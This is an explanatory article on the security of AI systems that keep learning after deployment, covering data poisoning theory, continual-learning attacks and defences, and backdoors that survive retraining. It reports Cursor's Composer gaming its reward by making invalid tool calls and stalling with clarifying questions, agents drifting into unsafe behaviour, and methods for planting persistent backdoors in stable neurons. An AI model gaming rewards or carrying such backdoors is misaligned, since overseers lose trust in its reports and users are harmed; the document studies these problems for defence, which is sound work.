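# Securing Autonomous Software That Keeps Learning After Deployment

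## What a learning system changes in itself, and who can influence it

Most software changes only when its makers ship a new version, but some deployed systems also change themselves. They retrain on live data, keep notes in lasting memory, or write new tools and code for themselves. Companies build them this way because a system that adjusts to its users is often more useful. This ability also creates a security problem, because anyone who can influence what the system learns can influence how it later behaves, often without breaking into anything.

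Microsoft ran into this problem in March 2016, when it launched Tay, a chatbot designed to sound like a young, good-natured American woman, on Twitter. Within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the account began parroting racially and politically charged messages and then generated its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Microsoft apologised two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The users only had to write to Tay, as Microsoft had invited them to do, and did not need to break into a server. A program can repeat abuse without learning anything, but the messages Tay later generated suggest that users had changed what it produced unprompted. eWeek's report does not explain how this happened.

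Ten years later, some companies deliberately let users' behaviour reshape a product on a schedule. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, is one example. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 and has just renamed the editor Grok Build (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026). Cursor's own coding model, Composer, learns from its users through reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions to Composer's work into reward signals, and uses these to calculate how to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through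 test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions, and releases it if the results are good.

One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions in a day. The team wants this speed so that its training data comes from the same version it is training, because older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

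The contributors to this process are ordinary users. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on the data of anyone who turns on "Privacy Mode", but it may train on other users' prompts, code snippets, codebase data and editor actions. Codebases often contain other people's code, so the contributors probably include people without Cursor accounts. Cursor also offers larger models. Its *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that trillions of tokens of Cursor data went into that model, and its *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer training run on a bigger base. Neither announcement mentions a five-hour cycle, so the claim of continual retraining should cover only Composer.

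### Learned state and the update loop

Retraining changes Composer's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Other systems change other parts of themselves. Learned state is the general term: everything a deployed system has changed in itself through experience. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, divide it among four places. An email assistant that picks up its owner's habits could use all of them:

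- The model's weights. The assistant's maker might retrain it on drafts that the owner corrected.
- Memory, which is text that the system saves and reads again later, such as a note that the printing firm's invoices go into a folder for urgent payments.
- Tools and skills, meaning code or written procedures that the system keeps for reuse. The assistant might write a short script that pulls the amount and due date out of an invoice.
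- Workflow code, which sets the order of steps and decides which component does what. The assistant might drop the step at which it asks before filing.

Some of these places are easier to inspect than others. An engineer can read a memory note and delete it, but nobody can read a weight change that way. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody can precisely reverse a weight change either. Engineers can restore a saved copy of the whole model, but this also discards everything useful the model has learned since the copy was made.

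Lin and colleagues call a system "self-evolving" only if a measure of success guides its changes, the changes outlast the session, and the system itself decides when and what to change. A memory that stores every conversation does not qualify. Composer arguably doesn't either, since Cursor runs the retraining. The wider notion of learned state is more useful for security, because a false note in a store-everything memory can mislead the system in a later session just as well.

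Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the whole process of change as θ′ = f(θ, τ, r). Here θ stands for the system's changeable parts (model, memory, tools and workflow), τ for the record of what it did on a task, r for the feedback it received, and f for the rule that turns these into the updated parts, θ′. Chen and colleagues break f into separate steps. That helps, because an attacker can push at each step and a defender can put a check there. In the email assistant the update loop runs like this:

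1. The assistant observes. An invoice arrives from the printing firm, and the assistant files it under "Accounts" and keeps a record of having done so.
2. It receives feedback. The owner moves the invoice to the urgent folder. She types no instruction; the correction is the signal.
3. It proposes changes to itself. One candidate is a note about this firm's invoices. A broader one is a rule that every invoice is urgent.
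4. It selects a candidate, or decides to change nothing. Chen and colleagues use two quantities here: an estimate of how useful a change δ would be, û(δ), and a condition c(δ), which stands for the evidence that the change is safe and authorised.
5. It commits the change. The note enters the assistant's memory, and the next invoice from the firm goes to the urgent folder.

The loop then starts again, with the altered assistant doing the observing.

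Composer's cycle has the same steps. Users' reactions are the feedback, the calculated weight adjustment is the proposal, the test suites are the selection step, and deployment is the commit. Selection depends on keeping test material out of training, but such material can end up there by accident. Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its codebase was included in Grok 4.5's training data, giving that model an advantage of unclear size on CursorBench.

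Chen and colleagues insist on keeping û and c separate. Evidence that a change helped on the last ten emails is not permission to apply it everywhere. They similarly distinguish permission to store an item from what they call activation authority, the right of a stored item to influence a later decision. The assistant may reasonably keep a supplier's message announcing new bank details, but that doesn't mean the message may determine where the next payment goes. Much of the trouble with lasting memory comes from systems that treat permission to store something as permission to act on it.

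### Who the attacker is

Most of the attacks that matter here need only append access, which lets a person add data, feedback or text to what the system observes but not change what it has already stored. Tay's users had append access, and so does anyone who knows the email owner's address. A Cursor user with Privacy Mode off also has it, although one account contributes a tiny share of billions of tokens, and Jackson and colleagues describe no attack by this route.

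Write access is the ability to directly edit the stored state, such as the weights, the memory database or the folder of skills. An attacker usually gets it by stealing credentials, compromising a server or working for the company. Ordinary access controls, such as passwords and permissions, exist to prevent this. They do much less against append access, because the system is designed to take in outside material.

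A careless design can turn append access into something close to write access. If the assistant copies sentences from incoming mail directly into its memory, a stranger who can only send mail controls some of what the memory contains.

An attacker who can influence a learning system may want it to misbehave in a chosen way, such as by treating one fraudulent firm's invoices as routine. A backdoor is a version of this in which the misbehaviour stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. The attacker may also want to make the system worse in general. For example, a spam filter might be made to reject so much legitimate mail that its administrators switch it off, after which everything gets through. A third aim is to make the system reveal information about its internal state, such as what it has learned from other people.

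*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks along three axes. The first is whether the attacker influences training (causative) or only probes the learner (exploratory). The second is whether the attack is aimed at particular inputs (targeted) or any input (indiscriminate). The third is whether it gets harmful inputs accepted as normal (integrity) or causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable (availability). Poisoning is causative, and the paper warns that continuous training may make it easier, because a learner that keeps changing gives an adversary the chance to shape the changes.

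The scheme has held up well, though leaks fit awkwardly into an axis that covers only integrity and availability. Barreno and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows which learning algorithm the system uses. This is a standard precaution in security, and it suits the present case because Cursor has published an outline of its cycle.

### What poisoning is not

Poisoning means supplying data, feedback or text so that the system learns what the attacker wants it to learn. Several other problems look like poisoning to an outside observer.

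A spammer who words a message so that it gets past a filter misleads the filter without changing it, and the remedy is a better filter. Barreno calls this an exploratory attack. It works even on systems that never learn after release.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a language model that reads them follows them as if its user had written them. Lin and colleagues observe that in an agent with no lasting state, the damage ends with the session because a reset returns the agent to its baseline. In an agent that learns, the same text can enter long-term memory, shape new weights or become a tool, and it then persists without further action by the attacker. Their case studies of two open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes, concern this kind of persistence. Injected text counts as poisoning only if the system commits it to lasting state.

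Harmful drift can also occur without an attacker. Shao and colleagues call this misevolution, and they found it in all four places where learned state can be stored.

Their clearest result on memory comes from a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. The agent worked on software-repair tasks for three rounds and distilled strategies from its own attempts. When the researchers then asked it for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its context. The rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent without memory also had much less text in its context, so part of the drop in refusals may come from extra coding text of any kind. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought refusals back up to only 66.9%.

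Drift can be abrupt. In one simulation, researchers ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of conversation and tested it on ten queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. This was one run on one model, but the mechanism is easy to follow. Drift like this can be hard to distinguish from poisoning, because a dishonest customer who wanted to teach the agent to hand out refunds would have sent the same request and left the same rating.

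The team also gave seven leading models of 2025 histories in which one kind of response had always been well received. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated that response even when it harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Without memory, none of the models responded unsafely to these queries. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the 60% figure measures how strongly these models followed a skewed record, but not how often such records arise in practice.

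Weights drifted more gradually. Shao and colleagues tracked models that set themselves coding problems and then trained on solving them, and over 200 training steps the share of safe responses trended downward, although the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Workflow code drifted too. After 20 rounds of automatic tuning for coding performance, one system's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The tuned workflow looked innocent: it generated three answers and combined them. In doing so it favoured more detailed answers, and for a malicious request the detailed answer could be the one that worked. When agents built on eight different models reused tools that they had written themselves, on average 65.5% of the test cases ended unsafely. (A further experiment, in which agents imported outside code with malicious parts planted in it, has an attacker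 in it and so belongs with poisoning.)

Composer has learned unintended behavior in live use. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Without intervention, editing rates would have fallen steeply. Cursor's engineers caught the second problem through monitoring and changed the training signal in both cases.

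Jackson and colleagues draw from this the optimistic conclusion that each attempt to game the reward becomes in effect a bug report. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users who are trying to get work done will object. This is a fair point about honest users who notice the fault, but it is less reassuring about flaws that users cannot see, such as a subtle security hole in code that runs well. The argument fails when the contributor is hostile, because the attacker then controls the reaction that should expose the fault.

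### No known good copy

An administrator who suspects tampering with ordinary software can compare the installed program with the copy its maker released. If the two differ and nobody installed an update, something is wrong. This method works because the program is not supposed to change by itself.

A learning system is supposed to change after its last check, so a difference from the checked copy does not alone show tampering. Comparing today's Composer with yesterday's would show that many weights had changed, but not whether any of those changes came from someone deliberately trying to influence the model rather than from satisfied programmers. The email assistant's memory is readable, but a note that one supplier's invoices need no confirmation looks the same whether it came from the owner's habits or the supplier's own messages.

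Lin and colleagues write that a static agent's weights and tools serve as fixed anchors for its defences, while a self-evolving agent has "no immutable anchor", since even the logic that does the checking can change. This is true of a system that can rewrite its own safeguards, but it seems too strong for many deployed systems, because a designer can keep some parts out of the learning loop's reach. Cursor's test suites sit outside the model they evaluate, and an email assistant can have frozen weights while only its memory grows.

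Fixed parts still support a weaker check than a master copy does. A test suite covers only the behaviours someone thought to test, and Chen and colleagues note that a system that passes the controls in force at one step may still miss requirements that nobody wrote down. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that gradual attacks on a continuously trained learner may be hard to detect, and a system that replaces itself several times a day gives an attacker many chances to make small changes. They also noted that fixing more of the learner in advance leaves an attacker less room to influence it, but limits what it can learn from everyone else.

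## How far poisoned data can move a learner, and when it looks like real change

An attacker who can only add data has to change a learning system in small steps. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far such steps can move one learner, a detector that guards a web server against unusual requests. The detector is much simpler than a language model, so the conflict between adapting to new data and resisting an attacker is easy to see.

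### Moving an average one point at a time

The detector converts each request into a point, with similar requests close together, and keeps the average of these points. A request within a fixed radius r of the average counts as normal, and anything further away raises an alarm. Traffic changes over time, so the detector updates its average with the requests it accepts.

Suppose an attacker with only append access has a malicious request that lies outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov prove that the best move is to first send a different request at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious one. The detector accepts it, and the average and the accepted region both shift slightly that way, so the next request can lie a little further out. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current average, which is realistic because anyone who can watch the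 same traffic can compute nearly the same average.

The displacement, D = (c_i − c_0) · a / r, measures the attacker's progress as the number of radii the centre has moved towards the malicious request. Here c_0 is the original centre, c_i is the centre after i attack points, r is the radius, and a is the unit vector from c_0 towards the malicious request. A malicious request that starts 4 radii from the centre gets through at D = 3, because it is then only one radius away.

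Each attack point lies one radius beyond the current centre. In an average over m points, one such point moves the centre by 1/m of a radius. What happens next depends on whether the detector throws old data away:

- A detector that keeps everything starts with n honest points, and its average covers more points each time. The first attack point moves the centre by 1/(n + 1), the second by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points the sum of these steps is at most ln(1 + i/n). To reach a displacement D, the attacker needs about n(e^D − 1) points, which grows exponentially with D. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006.
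- A detector with a fixed window always averages over n points. Every attack point moves the centre by 1/n, so after i points D = i/n, and the attacker needs nD points.

With n = 1,000, the costs compare as follows.

| Displacement needed (D) | Attack points if the detector keeps everything | Attack points with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 200 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
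| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

In both kinds of detector, the attack reaches D = 3 when the original honest data's share of the average has fallen to about 5%. If the detector keeps everything, the attacker can only dilute the honest data by adding more points, and each new point counts for less than the one before. A fixed window makes the attack easier because it discards honest data whenever a new point comes in.

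Keeping all past data has a drawback, though. Honest traffic shifts the detector in the same way as poisoned traffic, so a detector that an attacker can hardly move is also slow to follow a real change. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. Doubling the window size n doubles the effort an attack requires, but it also roughly doubles the time the detector needs to adapt.

The result of exactly i/n applies to a detector that removes one point's worth of its current average at each step. Removing a random point gives the same result on average, and removing the oldest point is no safer. Removing the stored point most similar to the new one is more promising because it keeps the stored data varied, but in simulations the attack still progressed in proportion to the number of points, and faster when requests had more features. On real web traffic with a window of 250 points,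 the attacker had to overwrite at most 35% of them to get any one of 20 exploits accepted.

The top row of the table shows that giving the learner a long memory hardly increases the amount of poisoned data needed for a small displacement. This matters because a small displacement was all the attacker needed in the web traffic that Kloft and Laskov tested.

### When most of the data is honest

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Usually honest users are sending data as well, and their requests pull the centre back.

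Suppose the attacker controls a fraction v of the incoming data and the detector has a fixed window. As before, each attack point pushes the centre outwards by 1/n of a radius. Honest points lie, on average, at the original centre, so once the centre has moved D radii, each one pulls it back by an average of D/n. The average push per incoming point is therefore v/n, and the average pull is (1 − v)D/n. These balance at D = v/(1 − v), which the expected displacement cannot exceed however long the attack lasts.

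If the attacker controls 10% of the data (v = 10%), the centre can move at most 0.11 radii. To move it 3 radii (D = 3), the attacker needs 75% of the data. With n = 1,000 and v = 10%, the centre moves 90% of the way to its limit within about 2,600 requests, counting honest ones, and then hardly moves. Individual runs vary around the expected value, but they vary less as the window and the number of points grow.

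This guarantee is much stronger than the exponentially growing effort needed to move a detector that keeps all its data, but it assumes that honest requests always come from the same distribution, centred on the detector's starting point. That assumption fits poorly with a detector that keeps learning because traffic changes. If the honest average moves some distance towards the malicious request, the same balance argument gives a limit of that distance plus v/(1 − v). An attacker could therefore wait for traffic to shift in a useful direction and use poisoned data only for the remaining distance.

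The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts all honest requests. In practice, as the centre moves away, some of them fall outside the radius and stop pulling it back, so the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the system restore a safe earlier state and pause learning if the detector rejects more than a fraction α of honest requests. With this safeguard, the limit on displacement becomes (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)). For v = 10% and α = 0.5%, it is 0.117, slightly above the simpler model's 0.111.

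To use this rule, an operator has to know which alarms are false. The researchers measured the false-alarm rate on 500 requests they knew were harmless. For a live system, they suggest holding new data back for perhaps 24 hours and estimating the rate before the detector learns from the data. But a genuine change in traffic also causes false alarms, so the rule may stop the detector from learning just when it most needs to. An attacker could also try to trigger this halt to make the detector go out of date.

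Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the attacker needed to control between about 5% and 15% of the traffic to get a given exploit accepted. By these figures, an attacker who controlled 10% could get five of the 20 accepted. For one exploit, the formula gave a threshold of 15.2%, and the simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

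Buying a tenth of the traffic to a very busy site would be expensive, but it would cost much less on a small site or on a service where one person can open many accounts. This is one reason for designers to limit each contributor's influence.

### When the learner fits a model

Most learning systems fit a model to their data, which gives an attacker more ways to influence the result than if the system only computed an average. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied classifiers that adjust their weights a little after every example. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and engineers often reduce it as training goes on. The attacker in the study was stronger than one with append access, because it knew the whole stream of examples in advance and could alter a limited number of them.

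The best examples for an attacker to alter depended on the learning rate. When the rate stayed constant or fell slowly, and only the final classifier mattered, the attack concentrated on the end of the stream. A classifier whose rate falls quickly depends heavily on the first few examples it sees, so the attack on it concentrated on the beginning and did more damage than the attacks on the other learners.

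Long memory protects the detector that keeps every point because its first n points are honest. If an attacker is present from the start, a learner with long memory keeps the poisoned data too. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no classifier depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging many recent versions of the weights. They expected this to help but did not test it.

A designer can also filter the data before the model learns from it. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) compares several filters, assuming that the attacker knows the filter but cannot alter the clean initial data from which the designer built it. A filter that only limits the size of each example never stops the attacker from bringing the model as close as desired to a chosen target, and the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with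 the logarithm of the precision required. The most effective filter, Slab, measures how far each example lies from the average of its own class, along the line between the two class averages, and rejects those that lie too far. For some settings the theory shows that no attacker can reach the target, even though the filter lets through 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

A filter this strict also prevents the model from learning from the clean examples it rejects. The lowest error rates mostly came from filters that kept 70% or 90% of the clean data. A filter built from early data will reject more clean examples if conditions change and new data no longer resembles the old.

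The most useful result in the 2019 paper compares two invented tasks. In both, the attacker can add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and faces the same weak filter. In the first task, each example is either 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. The attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. The second task has 10,000 features, and each clean example carries information about only one of them. In this task, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples with more than 99% probability.

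The two cases differ because a single honest example repairs the simple classifier, while the large task needs thousands of honest examples to cover every feature. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri found the same pattern in real data, where film reviews were the easiest to poison and a small medical dataset the hardest. So the attacker's share of the data does not determine the damage by itself. The limit of v/(1 − v) applies to the averaging detector, and designers of larger models cannot rely on it.

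### Learning one batch after another

Larger systems usually learn in batches, as Composer does in its five-hour cycles. Researchers call this continual learning and each batch a task. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, ICML 2026) examines when such a learner can still approach the right answer while someone is poisoning its tasks.

They consider learners that choose new weights w_t for task t by this rule:

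w_t = the w that minimises (average error on task t) + ½‖w − w_{t−1}‖²_{H_t}

The first term favours weights that fit the new data. The second penalises moving away from the previous weights, w_{t−1}, and methods with such a penalty are called regularisation-based. The matrix H_t sets how strong the penalty is in each direction. If H_t is very large, the weights stay where they are and the learner does not learn the new task, while if it is very small, the learner fits the new task but may lose what it learned earlier. Many established methods have this form, including elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

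Hu and Duan describe an attack along three dimensions. T stands for the total number of tasks.

- Frequency. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to T. It is infrequent if that number stays below some fixed figure, however long the system runs.
- Size. Each poisoned task has a budget M, which limits the average squared size of the changes to its data. The attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
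- Shift. A shifted attack pushes the data in some direction on average. In a non-shifted attack the changes average out to zero, so the attacker only adds noise.

| Frequency | Size | Shift | Can the learner still approach the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee is possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | No guarantee is possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Yes, with a check that compares successive tasks |
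| Frequent | Bounded | Not shifted | Yes, and faster with penalties designed for the attack |

The proofs of the two positive results concern linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and assume that the correct weights are the same for every task. The proof of faster learning in the last row also requires the vulnerable directions in the data to stay the same over time.

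### What the impossibility theorem covers

The proof of the negative results uses a very small example, in which a learner estimates one fixed number, such as a machine's normal temperature of 20 degrees. Each task supplies one noisy reading. The update rule sets the new estimate to an average of the old estimate, with weight c_t, and the new reading, with weight 1 − c_t. A stronger penalty means a larger c_t.

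The attacker adds the same amount Δ to every reading, say 2 degrees. If w_0 is the starting estimate and w* the true value, the average error after T tasks is

Δ + (c_1 × c_2 × … × c_T)(w_0 − w* − Δ).

The product of the weights c_t is the influence the starting estimate still has. Any choice of penalties leads to one of two bad outcomes. If the product shrinks to zero, the estimate settles at 22 degrees. If it does not, some of the starting error remains forever, and the learner would fail even without an attacker.

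Large attacks can keep the error from ever disappearing, even when they don't shift the readings on average. Averaging T noisy readings normally divides the variance of the result by T. If the attacker adds noise whose variance grows in proportion to T, the averaging only cancels that growth.

The abstract of *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* describes this as a limit beyond which "no defense succeeds" in regularisation-based continual learning, and the paper's lay summary describes some attacks as "fundamentally too powerful". The theorem is narrower. It covers only learners that follow the update rule, which excludes methods that store old examples and systems that consult anything besides the incoming data. It also proves that bad problem instances exist, not that every problem is bad.

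The theorem rules out a guarantee that the error will shrink to zero, but the remaining error, 2 degrees in the example, may be tolerable. In the proof, the attacker poisons every task, but poisoning one task in ten would also count as frequent, and plain averaging would then end up only about 0.2 degrees off.

### An attack that imitates a real change

Hu and Duan attribute their result to the attacker's changes becoming statistically indistinguishable from legitimate ones. In the temperature example, readings of a 20-degree machine with 2 degrees added look exactly like genuine readings of a 22-degree machine. This ambiguity also affects methods that don't use regularisation. A learner that stored every reading it received would have the same problem if 2 degrees had been added to all of them.

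The general argument has three premises:

1. The learner has to accept genuine changes in its data, because otherwise it cannot adapt.
2. An attacker can supply the same data that a genuine change would produce.
3. The learner has only the data to go on.

If all three hold, the learner receives identical input from the attack and the real change, so no algorithm can distinguish them. The learner must either accept both or refuse both.

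A learner needs to accept genuine changes, but it doesn't have to accept them immediately. Waiting for a week of consistent evidence gives people time to notice that something is wrong. This helps less against an attacker who can imitate a genuine change for that long.

A change is easier to fake when fewer data sources would normally show it. If a machine has one sensor, an attacker only needs to control that sensor. If a thousand independent sensors would all register a real rise in temperature, the attacker needs to control most of them. The limit of v/(1 − v) expresses the same idea for the averaging detector.

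The easiest premise to remove is that the learner has only the data. Suppose the email assistant from the previous section receives a message in which the printing firm announces new bank details. A fraudster could write the same message word for word, so the text alone can't show whether the firm sent it. The owner can find out by calling the firm on a number she already has.

The same fix works for the temperature example. Suppose an engineer occasionally takes a reading with an instrument that the attacker cannot reach. If single readings typically vary by about 4 degrees, the average of 100 independent readings is accurate to about 0.4 degrees, so a false shift of 2 degrees would stand out. A shift of 0.2 degrees would be hard to detect, but it would also do less harm. A trusted test set can serve the same purpose for a larger model.

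Outside knowledge can also fail. A fraudster may be writing from the firm's real mailbox, and a test written before a genuine change may count the correct new behaviour as an error. But these are ordinary problems that a designer can work on. The impossibility argument is best read as a reason to give the system a source of information that its contributors do not control.

### Comparing each task with the one before

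When attacks are rare, a defender can learn more from the data alone, because honest tasks outnumber poisoned ones and a poisoned task stands out from its neighbours.

An unusually large change in the weights can mean that the latest task is poisoned, or that an honest task is pulling the model back from earlier poisoning, so looking for large changes is not enough. The task-to-task check that Hu and Duan propose is meant to distinguish these cases. It combines the last two updates, w_t − w_{t−1} and w_{t−1} − w_{t−2}, so that the influence of everything before them cancels out. The resulting score depends on how much the last two tasks differ from each other. In the temperature example, the calculation recovers the difference between two successive readings.

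If the score is far above its recent average, the system discards the last two updates and restores the earlier weights, because it cannot tell which of the two tasks was poisoned. For linear regression in which the attacker changes only the labels, Hu and Duan prove that the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks. Ten poisoned tasks can therefore do up to a hundred times as much damage as one, but the damage fades as the system keeps learning and T grows.

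The check was tested on two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split into 100 tasks, ten of which were chosen at random and poisoned. It caught every attack in both collections. On CIFAR-100, the protected model's accuracy stayed close to that of a model that was not attacked, while unprotected models learned more slowly. Accuracy alone gave no clear warning because it stayed fairly stable during the attacks.

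In its full form, the check stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, or about three trillion for a model with only a million weights. An approximation reduces this to a small multiple of p.

The check also can't always distinguish attacks from real changes. An attacker who adds the same 2 degrees to every reading creates no difference between successive tasks, so the score stays low. A sudden genuine change does create a difference, so the check would discard it. Under the published algorithm, the system then starts comparing again with fresh tasks. If the change is permanent, the next two tasks agree with each other and the system accepts them. The same would happen if an attacker started poisoning every task at that moment. The check works well against isolated attacks because it uses persistence to identify real changes.

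Discarding tasks doesn't work against frequent but bounded noise, because the system would discard nearly everything. Hu and Duan instead keep every task and strengthen the penalty in the directions to which the weights are most sensitive, since an attacker who can add only a limited amount of noise does the most damage there. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, this made learning faster and reduced the loss of accuracy under attack.

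### Poisoning a single task

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, assume a much weaker attacker, who controls the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or any other task. A company that sells one batch of training images to a firm with many suppliers could be such an attacker. "Exemplar-free" means that the learner stores no examples from earlier tasks.

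The attacks use ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, and leave the labels correct. The simplest attack blurs every image in the task. A "bait attack" blurs only the images in half of the classes. The model can then tell some classes apart by their blurriness, so it may learn less about what the objects look like.

In one experiment, the researchers divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and blurred one of the two classes in the third task. They trained the model with Learning without Forgetting, a standard method designed to preserve a model's earlier outputs. By the end of training, accuracy on the earlier tasks was 43.8%, compared with 62.3% without the attack. Accuracy on the later tasks, whose data was clean, was 50.2% instead of 63.9%. When they trained a model on all the classes at once, the same poison reduced accuracy only on the poisoned task.

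This is because a model trained on everything at once learns from clean images alongside the blurred ones, while a continual learner trains on the poisoned task alone, with no old data to correct the effect on its weights. The damage was smaller for EWC, but EWC had little accuracy to lose, since it scored only 18.2% overall on this problem without any attack.

A stronger penalty for changing the model is only a partial defense. When Pawlak and colleagues raised the penalty tenfold, the loss of accuracy fell from 12.6 to 7.4 percentage points on future tasks but rose from 3.1 to 7.1 on past tasks. The attacks also need to corrupt most of the task, and blurring 80% of the images in the chosen classes did far less damage than blurring all of them.

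Checking accuracy on held-out data may not catch such an attack, because in this setting the held-out data comes from the same delivery as the training data and contains the same blur. A model that has learned to rely on blurriness does reasonably well on it. This attack, too, can look like a real change, because the blurred images could have come from an honest supplier with a poor camera.

Pawlak and colleagues propose a detection method that needs one early task that the defender assumes is clean. After each later task, the system compares the model's internal activity before and after training, layer by layer. If the difference builds up across the layers faster than it did for the clean task, the system treats the new task as poisoned, restores the weights it saved before training on it, and moves to the next task.

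With the simplest threshold, the method caught 80% of the attacks that blurred every class and 60% of the bait attacks, and it wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. In a system that attackers seldom target, most of the alarms could be false. If 10 tasks in 1,000 carried a bait attack, the method would catch about six of them and raise about 22 false alarms, each of which would throw away honest data.

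Storing old examples worked better in these experiments. With 2,000 stored images, the attack damaged accuracy on the poisoned task but barely affected past and future tasks. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this protection is somewhat artificial, because an attacker limited to one task cannot have poisoned the stored images earlier. Hu and Duan's experiments support their caution. iCaRL, which stores old examples, did better than EWC when ten tasks in 100 were poisoned, but significantly worse than the regularisation-based methods when attacks were frequent.

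## Hidden behaviour that survives further learning or appears because of it

The poisoning described so far mostly changes how a learner treats ordinary inputs, so users may notice it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the system behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. For example, an email assistant with a backdoor might handle invoices properly but pay without asking whenever the footer contains a certain phrase. Ordinary tests seldom reveal a backdoor because they seldom contain the trigger. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the system does what the attacker wanted.

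In a system that keeps learning, it also matters when the hidden behaviour works. Three kinds of attack are easy to confuse:

- A persistent backdoor works as soon as the attacker has planted it, and it still works after the system has learned other things.
- In accumulative poisoning, the attacker prepares a model over many updates that look harmless, and then a single further update ruins it.
- A delayed backdoor does not work at first, even if a tester happens to use the right trigger. It becomes active only after the system has gone on learning for some time.

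### Does further learning wash a backdoor out?

A developer might hope that ordinary retraining will gradually remove any backdoor, because neural networks tend to forget old tasks as they learn new ones, and clean data contains no examples of the backdoor's trigger.

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, tested whether backdoors survive further learning in an image classifier that learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time. They planted three well-known kinds of backdoor during the first task, then trained the model on four more tasks with Learning without Forgetting. The backdoors weakened as the model learned. They traced one example, a picture of a dog with the trigger in one corner, which the model went back to classifying as a dog after two or three new tasks.

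The researchers then designed backdoors to last. They had noticed that later training hardly changes some neurons, particularly those that matter most for an earlier task. In one test, 200 such neurons changed by 0.05 on average over the next four tasks, while 200 randomly chosen neurons changed by 0.36. Guo and colleagues used this in the second of two attacks:

- The blind task backdoor hides in the training code. The attacker alters the part that calculates the model's error, so that the code adds triggers to some examples and rewards the wrong answer. It runs on every task, and the attacker never sees the data.
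- The latent task backdoor needs control over the training of one task only. The attacker places the backdoor in the neurons that matter most for that task, and honest developers train all the others.

Both attackers need more than append access. One could be the author of a popular code library, and the other a company that supplies a partly trained model.

The team tried both attacks on six continual-learning methods. Four were regularisation-based, including EWC, and two replayed real or generated examples from earlier tasks. Across three image datasets and two network designs, the latent backdoor succeeded on about 90% of triggered images on average, and on 82% in the combination where it did worst. Average accuracy on clean images fell by at most about five percentage points. An orange ball in real photographs also worked as a trigger 82% to 86% of the time. In a text classifier that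 learned ten tasks, the trigger was a baseball player's name, and it still worked 85% of the time after the last task.

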